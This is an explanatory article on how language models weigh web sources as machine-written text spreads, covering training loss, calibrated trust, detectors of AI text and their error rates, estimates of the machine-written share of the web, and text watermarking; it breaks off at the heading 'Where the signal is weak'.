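# How language models should weigh sources when much of the web is machine-written

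## What it means for a language model to trust a source

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers train these models on very large collections of documents, most of them from the web, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. When a chatbot gives the year a bridge opened or the dose of a medicine, the claim usually comes from a page that someone published.

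Machine text, meaning text that a language model wrote wholly or largely, makes up a growing share of the web, and some people publish pages specifically to change what chatbots answer. Human readers have old habits for deciding whom to believe, but a model has only what its training and its designers supply. Trust therefore needs a plain definition before anyone can ask whether a model has too much of it. Here it describes behaviour, and a model trusts a source to the degree that the source's statements change the model's answers.

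### Two routes into an answer

A claim can enter a language model through training. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in its corpus, the collection of documents it is trained on. Each document slightly shifts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The model doesn't store the document itself or a list of its training documents, and a claim remains only as a somewhat higher probability that certain words will follow certain others.

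Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A search system turns the user's question into a query, fetches some pages and adds extracts from them to the model's input with the question. The model predicts an answer from all of that input. An AI search tool is a chatbot that does this on the web and cites sources in its answers. The model can compare the extracts because they are in the same input. If the tool includes each page's address and date, the model also has some of the page's provenance, meaning who or what wrote it, who published it, when, and from which earlier sources.

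*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) calls the knowledge in a model's weights parametric and the knowledge in its input contextual. Models often ignore a supplied document that contradicts what they learned in pretraining, and the claims stored in their weights may also contradict each other.

Nobody outside the company can search the training corpus of most commercial models, which makes the two routes hard to tell apart. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) avoided this problem in *NanoKnow* by using nanochat, a family of small models trained on an open corpus of about 97 million web documents. For each of several thousand test questions, they counted the documents that actually answered it. Without any document in the input, the larger nanochat models (around two billion weights) were more than twice as accurate on questions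 answered by over fifty documents as on those answered by one to five. The smallest models answered almost no questions correctly in either group.

Adding a relevant passage to the input made the models much more accurate and less dependent on frequency. One model's accuracy on a set of real Google queries rose from 23% to 49%. Adding four irrelevant passages lowered it to 38% when the relevant passage was furthest from the question. Even with a good passage, the models did better when the corpus had also contained the answer. An answer from a retrieved page therefore still comes partly from memory, so fixing errors in retrieval does not fix errors in memory, or the reverse.

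### What the training loss measures

Pretraining adjusts the weights so as to lower a single number, the loss. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write it out token by token. In slightly different symbols:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big]$$

Here *D* is the corpus, *x* a document from it, *x<sub>i</sub>* the document's *i*-th token, θ the weights, and *p<sub>θ</sub>* the probability the model assigns to that token given all the earlier ones. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. No symbol represents whether a sentence is true or who published it, so a health ministry's page and a spam page with the same words contribute equally to the loss.

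Suppose 110 documents in a training corpus contain the words "The bridge opened in" followed by a year, which for simplicity is one token. A hundred documents give 1931 and ten give 1932. If the model puts probability *q* on 1931 and the rest on 1932, its total loss on that token is −100 log *q* − 10 log(1 − *q*). This is smallest where 100/*q* = 10/(1 − *q*), so the model learns to set *q* to 100/110, or about 91%, which is the share of the documents that give 1931.

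The calculation is the same even if the ten documents come from the bridge authority's archive and are right, while the hundred repeat a slip on a travel site. A model that puts 91% on 1931 has an average loss per document of 0.30 (in natural logarithms). If it put 99% on 1932, the true year, its average loss would be 4.19, and training would push it back towards the error. Putting 99% on 1931 also raises the loss, to 0.43, because the model is then more confident in that year than the corpus proportions support. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) splits the loss for its own training set in a similar way, into terms that the token frequencies fix in advance and one that depends on the model's predictions.

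The chatbot's answer depends on how it picks tokens. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it answers 1931 about ten times in eleven, but if it always picks the most likely token, it never answers 1932. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes both outcomes for corpora with conflicting answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that the optimal pretrained model matches the distribution of its training text, and that models may replicate the factual errors in it. Later training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so a finished chatbot does not merely reproduce the frequencies in its training text.

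Real pretraining also differs from the toy case because a model does not store each fact separately. It picks up regularities, and true statements may be more regular than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the right solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from frequency alone. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, this advantage disappeared at every model size. The result then depended on frequency. The model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong. The problems were synthetic and the models small, and the right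 solution did keep some advantage over one single-rule error of another kind. Still, a wrong year repeated on a hundred pages is much more like the consistent errors than the random ones.

A loss with no term for truth can still reward attention to truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) considers texts that each state two facts. In a truthful text both are correct, and in an untruthful one both are chosen at random. Suppose 80% of texts are truthful and each fact has ten possible values. A model that ignores the difference gives the correct second fact a probability of 82%. A model that uses the first fact as a clue can raise this to about 98% after a correct one and lower it to 10% after a wrong one, which reduces its loss. This works only if the text contains such a clue. If the travel site's page and the archive's page read alike, the model can't learn to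 tell them apart from the loss.

### Calibrated trust

A source's reliability is how often its claims are true. Calibrated trust means relying on a source as much as its reliability warrants, and for simple cases there is an exact formula. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) considers a question with four possible answers and a source that is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If answer X is correct, the source names X with probability *r*; if X is wrong, it names X with probability (1 − *r*)/3. When the source names X, a language model should therefore multiply its odds for X by the ratio of these probabilities, 3*r*/(1 − *r*).

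When a source that is right 70% of the time on questions with four options says the answer is X, a model should multiply its odds on X by 7. A model that had considered X as likely as not, at odds of 1 to 1, should move to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. If the source is right 25% of the time, which is chance level for four options, the factor is 1 and the model's estimate should not change. If the source is right less than 25% of the time, the model should consider X less likely than before.

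Two small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25%, or as zero. As the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift in log odds should have grown by 5.89, but it grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Guo and colleagues chose models this small because the method needs hundreds of runs per question, and they leave open whether much larger models respond the same way.

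On the web, a model isn't told how accurate a source is, so it has to know or infer it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different figure, and measured how far each model moved its answer. The paper distinguishes source discernment, which is moving more for reliable sites, from truth discernment, which is moving more when the new figure is closer to the truth than the model's own. For every model, including GPT-5, the correlation between movement and the site's reliability was between 0.02 and 0.06 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Larger and newer models were better at truth discernment but not at source discernment. All the models predate 2026, so the results may not hold for current ones.

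That experiment's measure is also weaker than calibration. A rank correlation shows only whether better sources influence the model more, so a model could rank every site perfectly and still give all of them far too much weight. Guo and colleagues' formula would detect this, but it requires a known error rate, which hardly any website has.

### Authorship, accuracy and independence

Who wrote a text, whether it is accurate, and whether it is independent of other texts are different questions, though discussions of machine text often confuse them. If an engineer misremembers the bridge's year in a memoir, the page is human-written and independent, but wrong. A web page that a language model writes from the authority's archive may give the right year, but it doesn't confirm the archive, because it has no other source. If a hundred travel writers copy one guidebook, their pages are all human-written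 but provide only one piece of evidence. How much such repetition should count is a separate problem.

Reliability is a property of a source, not of each claim it makes, so a site's record can only help predict whether its next page will be accurate. That prediction also depends on the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of Drugs.com, which deserves more credence about drugs than about films.

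*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) treats the reliability of sources, the independence of evidence and the handling of conflict as separate things a model can get wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) borrows a distinction from the psychology of testimony between vigilance about who is speaking and vigilance about whether what they say is coherent. Its experiments, over a million trials with six models, suggest that models don't always use the abilities they have. The models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but accepted them as valid when they had to combine several sources.

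Authorship gets confused with the other two because it can be a clue to them. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a reader can trace a human claim back to whoever said it first, and ask what that person knew and stood to lose. A reader can't do this with a language model's answer in a plain chat, because the answer draws on more sources than the model can name and no speaker stakes a reputation on it. This argument is strong for chat answers, but it applies less clearly when a named publisher puts out machine-written text with links to its sources, because a reader can still trace much of what it says. Plenty of anonymous human writing can't be traced either.

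### Where trust can be set

Developers and operators can raise or lower a source's influence at five points between the page and the answer.

1. Choosing the corpus. If a developer finds that the hundred pages giving 1931 are copies of one page and keeps only that one, the best prediction for 1931 falls from 91% to 1 in 11. After training, a correction is much harder, since it means changing the weights.
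2. Labelling documents. People adjust their reading to the source, but in ordinary pretraining all documents count as equivalent samples, as Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) note in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training. The loss stayed the same, but its predictions could now depend on the domain. A model with 1.6 billion weights matched the average test score of ordinary training on a third less data. That is a gain in efficiency, and not yet evidence that the model believed the better domains.
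3. Retrieving pages. A page that the search system never fetches has no influence by this route. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns users that the quality of an answer depends on the underlying sources and advises them to check the cited pages.
4. Weighing pages. Once the documents are in the input, instructions or further training can make the model count some for more than others. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate a site's reliability before answering, source discernment improved, though only to about 0.09.
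5. Testing the result. A test embodies a view of its sources too. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle contradictory evidence, treats all retrieved documents equally, so a clash between two good references counts the same as a clash with a conspiracy site. If the answer key for the bridge question came from the travel site, a model that answered 1932 would lose a mark.

The information available for judging a source depends on when it is judged. Someone assembling a corpus can compare millions of documents but has little time to examine each one, while an AI search tool handles a few pages and could look into each.

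To see whether machine authorship itself should change any of these five settings, suppose two pages have the same publisher, date, cited sources and record of accuracy, but a person wrote one and a language model wrote the other. If knowing which is which would improve a forecast of their accuracy or independence, a calibrated system should use that knowledge, though perhaps only when choosing a corpus or only when weighing pages. If it would not, a penalty for machine text only discards evidence. In practice, the publisher, sources and record are often missing, and a filter or search tool may have only a guess about authorship based on the wording.

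## Detecting machine text by its style, and how much of the web it makes up

A detector is a classifier that estimates from wording alone whether a text is machine-written. Developers can use detectors to filter a corpus, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the web comes from language models. Both uses depend on the detection rate, which is the share of machine text that a detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written text that it flags. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's output, would make detection easier, but only the model's operator can add them.

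### How detectors work

Pangram, a commercial detector used in several recent counts of machine-written text on the web, is a neural network trained to tell human texts from texts by language models. If the human examples were mostly restaurant reviews and the machine examples mostly essays, the network could do well just by telling reviews from essays. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a method to address this, called hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors. The developers find human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, have language models write matching texts, and train the classifier again on both.

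Pangram splits a text into segments, estimates the probability that each is machine-written, and combines these probabilities into a single label, as *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes. The company also offers a free model, Open Pangram, which gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Users set the threshold for flagging a text, and a lower threshold catches more machine text but produces more false positives.

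Classifiers can learn to rely on superficial cues when their training examples are carelessly prepared. *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) examined a popular test set and found that 98.5% of the texts from one Claude model contained simple giveaways, usually an opening such as "Here is". A classifier trained on these texts relied on the giveaways, which made it easier to fool by adding such a phrase to human writing. Good results on such a test set are weak evidence that a classifier will work on web pages, where most publishers would delete the opening.

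Other detectors need no labelled examples. They use an ordinary language model to measure how predictable a text is, usually by its perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss from the previous section, computed on a single text and divided by its number of tokens. Chatbot text tends to have low perplexity because chatbots mostly produce tokens that have high probability under a language model, while people choose unlikely words more often.

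The prompt can distort this measure. If someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe for a Mars base, the answer will contain words that a language model would rate as unlikely without the request. Binoculars, an open-source detector, allows for this by using two related language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are, on average, under the other at the same points in the text. Suppose the Mars recipe has a log-perplexity of 2.4 and a cross-perplexity of 3.2 on the same logarithmic scale, giving a ratio of 0.75. A person's version might score 3.2 on both, giving a ratio of 1. Binoculars flags texts with a low ratio, so it can catch the chatbot's recipe despite the odd subject.

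But the method is sensitive to formatting. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, tested Binoculars on the same machine-written texts, both as plain text and inside a web page's HTML. It detected 100% of the plain texts but 88.6% of the HTML versions, while Pangram's scores did not change.

### How often detectors are wrong

Old web pages are a good way to measure false positives, because people published little machine text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors on pages that a web archive had saved before 2022 and counted every flag as a mistake. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages. The researchers had set Open Pangram's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on a set of human-written test texts, but it flagged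 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of those that contained both English and another language.

The rates for English-only pages varied with the website and the length of the text:

| Pages saved before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
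| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Open Pangram's false positives clustered on particular sites, perhaps because their page templates triggered it. A corpus filter that used Open Pangram could therefore wrongly discard much of a site.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, puts the false positive rates of three commercial detectors (Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero) between 1.4% and 1.8%. The firm used 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's release. However, it took them from a web archive made in March 2026, so publishers may have rewritten some with AI before they were archived, and a few of the "false" positives could be correct.

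Detection rates are high for unedited chatbot text. Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, all from one style of prompt, and left them unedited. On average, GPTZero missed fewer than 0.1% of them, Pangram 1.4% and Copyleaks 2%. On RAID, a more varied test set with mostly 2023-era machine text, Visokay and colleagues found detection rates of 72% for Open Pangram and 73% for Binoculars. Their figures imply a rate of about 87% for Pangram 4. In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught 36% of machine text and Pangram 4 caught 71%.

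Even results on these test sets may overstate how well some detectors work on the web. Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of the machine text in the researchers' English test sets, but it flagged only 8–13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram had flagged. Nobody knows who wrote those pages, so Open Pangram might have been wrong about some of them, but its false positive rate is too low to explain most of the gap.

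**Edited text.** The correct answer is harder to define when a person and a model both worked on a text. *MixDetect* (2026) separates the scope of AI editing from its intensity and multiplies them to get an overall amount, so a complete rewrite of a tenth of an essay could score the same as light changes throughout. Visokay and colleagues tested 258 texts that people had written with current models, which typically supplied about three quarters of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. The Pangram models also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which a model had written less than a quarter of the tokens. Whether those flags are errors depends on what the user wants to find.

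*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI editing lacks the consistent style of text that a model writes from scratch, which is one reason edited text is difficult to detect. Editing still leaves some traces, such as the word "notably", which was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human writing. Researchers also have few good examples to test on, because most existing collections cover mixed authorship poorly, according to *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025).

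**Short text.** In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Binoculars caught 62% of machine texts of one to ten words, but wrongly flagged 35% of human texts that short. At 11 to 50 words, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 18%. Above 50 words, Pangram, Binoculars and a third detector were nearly perfect. These percentages are rough because the tests used only twenty texts of each kind per length group. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, which rules out most comments and social media posts.

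People writing in a second language may keep to common words, which could cause detectors that measure predictability to misclassify their text as machine-written. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram was not biased against non-native English speakers, but they were testing their own product, and newer versions have since replaced the one they tested. The high error rate on bilingual pages doesn't show whether detectors misclassify non-native writing, because a page can count as bilingual just for its menu or footer. There appear to be no independent error rates for current detectors on text by non-native writers.

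Detectors can also disagree about ordinary articles. *AI use in American newspapers* compares Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. The two detectors' labels matched on 88% of the articles. Nearly all the disagreements were over the 500 articles Pangram had flagged, 108 of which GPTZero labelled as human-written.

### What a flag is worth

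The chance that a detector's flag is correct depends on how common machine text is, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human-written text. If 1,000 of 10,000 pages are machine text, it flags 900 of them and 90 of the 9,000 human-written pages, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of the pages are machine text, it flags 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 human-written pages, so about 48% of its flags are correct.

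For a detection rate *s*, a false positive rate *f* and a true share of machine text π, the probability that a flagged page is machine text is

$$P(\text{machine} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Open Pangram detects 72% of machine text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. If 10% of pages are machine text, about 64% of the pages it flags are machine text. If only 1% of pages are, that share falls to 14%. Pangram 4's much lower false positive rate would raise the 14% to about 99%, if the rates from RAID and the old pages apply.

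Requiring two different detectors to agree is another way to reduce false positives. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged the same 0.3% of 1.77 million old English-language pages, about as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. But requiring agreement also lowers the detection rate. On RAID, both detectors flagged only 58% of the machine texts.

The same arithmetic applies when someone uses a detector to judge one person. Visokay and colleagues describe how, in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI. To work out from that flag how likely it is that AI wrote the story, the judges would need to know the detector's error rates on such stories and what share of entrants use AI to write them.

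### Correcting a count for detector error

A detector can be useful for counting even if it is unreliable on single pages, as long as its error rates are known. The share of pages it flags, *o*, consists of the machine text it catches and the human text it flags by mistake:

$$o = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\pi = \frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

The correction matters most when the observed share is close to the false positive rate. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on English web pages. It flagged 1.03% of .edu pages and 0.76% of .gov pages in their 2026 samples. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 0.03% for .edu and slightly less than zero for .gov, so on those assumptions the .gov figure provides no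 evidence of machine text.

Bestvater and colleagues' own data suggest a lower false positive rate on these sites. In 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages and 0.3% of .gov pages. If those are the false positive rates, the corrected shares for 2026 are about 0.6% and 0.5%, and roughly half of the 2026 flags on these sites would be false. Using a 72% detection rate instead of 90% raises the corrected shares only to about 0.7% and 0.6%.

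The .gov sample was also small. It had 669 pages in 2026, so 0.76% is about five flagged pages, and the increase since 2022 could easily be chance. The evidence of an increase is somewhat better for .edu, with about 16 flagged pages out of 1,571.

### How much of the web is machine text

Most counts of the web rely on one of two archives. Common Crawl is a nonprofit organisation that takes a snapshot of public web pages roughly once a month, and many developers use its data for training. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of pages, so researchers can look for the first copy of a page. Four counts from 2026 used these archives in different ways:

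| Count | Pages | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages from 49 Common Crawl snapshots, January 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected; includes substantial AI editing | 10% in July 2026; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites in the Internet Archive, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3, uncorrected; includes AI-assisted text | About 35% by mid-2025 |
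| Graphite | 55,400 English articles in Common Crawl, published January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of three detectors; mostly AI-generated articles | About 50% of new articles, level since early 2025 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, January 2019 to August 2026 | Two detectors, corrected for error; includes AI-edited text | 24% in August 2026; 33% of English-only pages |

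Much of the difference comes from the age of the pages. A Common Crawl snapshot contains many pages that people wrote years before ChatGPT, while Dolezal and colleagues and Graphite looked at new material. Within the Pew sample alone, the share rises from 10% to 35% when older pages are left out. The 35% figure is less certain because only 10–15% of pages have a publication date that the researchers could read, and these pages are not a random subset, according to Pew Research Center's methodology.

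The estimates also depend on the kind of page sampled. Graphite counted only articles and lists of at least 100 words, a format that companies produce in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. Dolezal and colleagues tested the longest paragraph on one page per website, so a small new business counted as much as a large publisher. Neither result is an estimate for the whole web. The share was much lower in American newspapers, where the study cited by Visokay and colleagues found AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles from summer 2025.

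Differing definitions can widen the gap further. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 report by the marketing company Ahrefs that 74% of new pages include AI content, but a page can include some AI content and still be mostly human work. All four 2026 counts are far below an older forecast. In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

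The hardest difference to explain is between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found on English-only pages. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, and their latest snapshots were a month apart. One reason for the gap is that Visokay and colleagues removed menus and similar material, then excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Long pages contain machine text about twice as often as short ones. They estimate that without these steps the detector would flag 13–19% of English pages, which is still above Pew's figure. Pew's detection threshold also flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study, so its stricter threshold may explain part of the remaining gap.

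Estimates for institutional sites show the same disagreement. Visokay and colleagues put the machine-written share at 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov, several times Pew's raw figures. Their method applies the same idea as the Rogan–Gladen formula, but it estimates the error rates along with the share of machine text and lets those rates vary by language, length and type of site. Some false positives remain, because the method still gives about 1.2% on .edu and 1.8% on .gov for December 2021, when the true shares were probably close to zero. The increases since then, 4.9 and 4.0 percentage points, may be a better guide to the true shares than the totals.

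The overall figure of 24% also depends on an assumption about how the detector's error rates have changed. There is no large set of web pages from after 2022 known to be human-written, so if a detector flags more pages each year, machine text may be spreading or the detector may be making more mistakes on human text. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates changed once, after 2021, and have stayed the same since. Under most variations of that model, the estimate stayed between 22% and 24%. When they let the false positive rate drift gradually in a smaller trial, it fell to between 9% and 22%. The growth of machine text is therefore much more certain than its exact share.

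Graphite's plateau is consistent with this growth. If half of new articles are machine-written and less than half of the rest of the web is, the overall share will keep rising as new articles accumulate. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

Machine text is also more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. In August 2026, machine text appeared on 12% of pages in the most connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27% in the least connected group, which is mostly small businesses, local groups and personal sites. Whether a page is machine-written is therefore partly a clue to what kind of site published it. A training filter that removes machine text would remove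 a larger share of pages from small sites, and if it improved accuracy, the improvement might come mostly from losing those publishers rather than from removing machine text. These figures don't measure how often readers or AI search tools see the pages, since a page can be in an archive and have no visitors.

### Is the web becoming less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web changes as machine text spreads. They compared the amount of AI text in each month's sample with six properties of the pages and found a significant relationship for two. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more often positive in tone (0.56). AI-written or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to each other than other sites were, though similarity was low in both groups. Their average score for positive tone was 0.70, compared with 0.34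 for the other sites.

These differences don't prove that AI caused the change. AI text increased steadily over the period, so anything else that increased steadily would correlate with it. Comparing AI sites directly with other sites avoids that problem, but the two groups may have different purposes. For example, if shop pages are more cheerful than support forums whoever writes them, and shops use AI more, then AI sites will be more cheerful even if AI has no effect on tone.

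The researchers found no significant change in writing style, links to other sites, or how repetitive the text was. They also found no significant rise in factual errors, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed errors were becoming more common. However, the test for factual errors was too small to be good evidence against a rise. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* accurately reports that only two of the six ideas had statistical support.

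To measure errors, Dolezal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini extract up to five factual claims from each page. They then asked 50 people recruited online to look for evidence and label each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of claims labelled refuted. Its correlation with AI text was −0.19, meaning that months with more AI text tended to have fewer errors, but a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27).

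Fifty people checking five pages each can cover at most 250 pages. Over 33 months, that is seven or eight pages a month, with fewer than 40 claims. Suppose 10% of claims on human-written pages are wrong and 20% on machine-written ones. As machine text grew from nothing to 35% of new sites, the overall error rate would rise only from 10% to 13.5%. With so few claims, chance would typically move each month's rate by about five percentage points. The expected correlation between the share of machine text and the error rate would be around 0.2, while a significant result required about 0.33. The test would probably not have detected an error rate on machine-written pages twice that on human-written ones, though it would probably have detected a rate of 50%.

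The test could not detect some errors. If a page invents a detail about an obscure local business, a checker may find nothing to refute it and choose "not enough evidence", which doesn't count as an error. The test could also miss a page that misleads through individually true claims. Because it compared whole months, the test did not directly measure whether machine-written pages were less accurate than human-written ones. Measuring that would require checking many more claims on pages of both kinds, matched by subject, date and type of publisher.

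## Watermarks and signed records of origin

A model's operator can mark a text's origin with either a watermark in the text or a signed record attached to a file. EU law has required operators to mark their models' output since August 2026.

### A limit on detection from wording

The difference between machine and human text limits how well any detector can tell them apart. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) quantifies this limit using the total variation distance, *V*, which is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between how often machine text and human text fall into the set. *V* is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

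The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most *V*. If *V* is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives the bound

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + V - \frac{V^2}{2}$$

where AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and at *V* = 0.1 no detector can exceed 0.595.

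Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that *V* grows with the amount of text, unless machine and human text are identical. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of machine-written sentences and 45% of human ones, independently each time. In 1,000 sentences, it would appear about 550 times if a machine wrote them and 450 times if a person did, so a cut-off at 500 would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. On a page of 40 sentences, a cut-off at 20 would still be wrong about a quarter of the time, and sentences on a real page are not independent. The result is therefore more useful for judging a whole website than a single page.

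The bound hardly limits detectors on unedited chatbot text today. Pangram's low error rates on the articles in Graphite's test imply that *V* was about 0.97 or more there. *V* could fall if models start to write more like people. A watermark raises *V* for anyone who has the key.

### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that changes how a model picks each token:

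1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, converts the previous token into a seed. A secret key can make the seed unpredictable to outsiders.
3. A random number generator uses the seed to divide the vocabulary into a green list, with a share *g* of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
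4. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token and converts the scores into probabilities.
5. It samples the next token from those probabilities.

If a green token and a red token are each 50% likely, a δ of 2 raises the green token's probability to 88%. A red token that starts at 99.9% falls only to 99.3%. A simpler version bans red tokens entirely, which would sometimes prevent a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

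Detection does not require the model. Anyone with the hash function and key can reconstruct the green list at each position and count the green tokens. A person who knows nothing of the lists will use green tokens at a rate of about *g*. For a text with *T* tokens, *G* of them green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1-g)}}$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected by chance.

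If half the vocabulary is green, a text of 200 tokens would have 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A detector that flags texts with *z* above 4 would flag those with at least 129 green tokens, and a human text would reach that about 3 times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked texts of this length with a small model and a δ of 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, so a typical one scores (159.5 − 100)/7.1, or about 8.4. The detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were predictable passages, typically ones in which the model reproduced human text from its training data.

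This false positive rate comes from the counting rule, whereas a style-based detector's rate depends on which human texts its developers tested. If only 1% of pages carried the watermark, more than 99% of the flags would still be correct. Repetition can make the calculation wrong, because a human page that uses the same green pair of words forty times gets forty green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each pair once fixes this.

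### SynthID-Text and its use at scale

The green list slightly changes how often a model uses each word. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* describes its three parts: a generator that makes a seed at each step from a secret key and the last few tokens, a sampling method that uses the seed, and a scoring function for detection.

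The sampling method is a tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens from its own probabilities, sometimes with repeats. In each round, the seed gives every token a value, 0 or 1 in the simplest version. Candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher value advances, with a coin toss to settle ties. The model writes the last remaining candidate.

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. If "overcast" has the value 1 and "grey" 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so its probability is 84%. If the values are reversed, it wins only when both draws are "overcast", which happens 36% of the time. If the values are equal, its probability stays at 60%. The average over the four equally likely assignments is exactly 60%, so the usual mix of words is unchanged. A green list with δ = 2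 would lower that average to about 57%.

The detector averages the values of the tokens in a text. Unmarked text averages 0.5, and the example above averages 0.62. Further rounds add more signal. If the model had been 99% sure of one word, the average would have been only 0.505.

Google DeepMind tested the method on part of the live traffic of Gemini, its chatbot, and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The *Nature* paper also describes how to combine the method with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up text generation, with negligible extra computation. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), by the media company Every.

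Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. Six older ones may not carry the mark reliably when a developer changes the model's sampling settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

### Where the signal is weak

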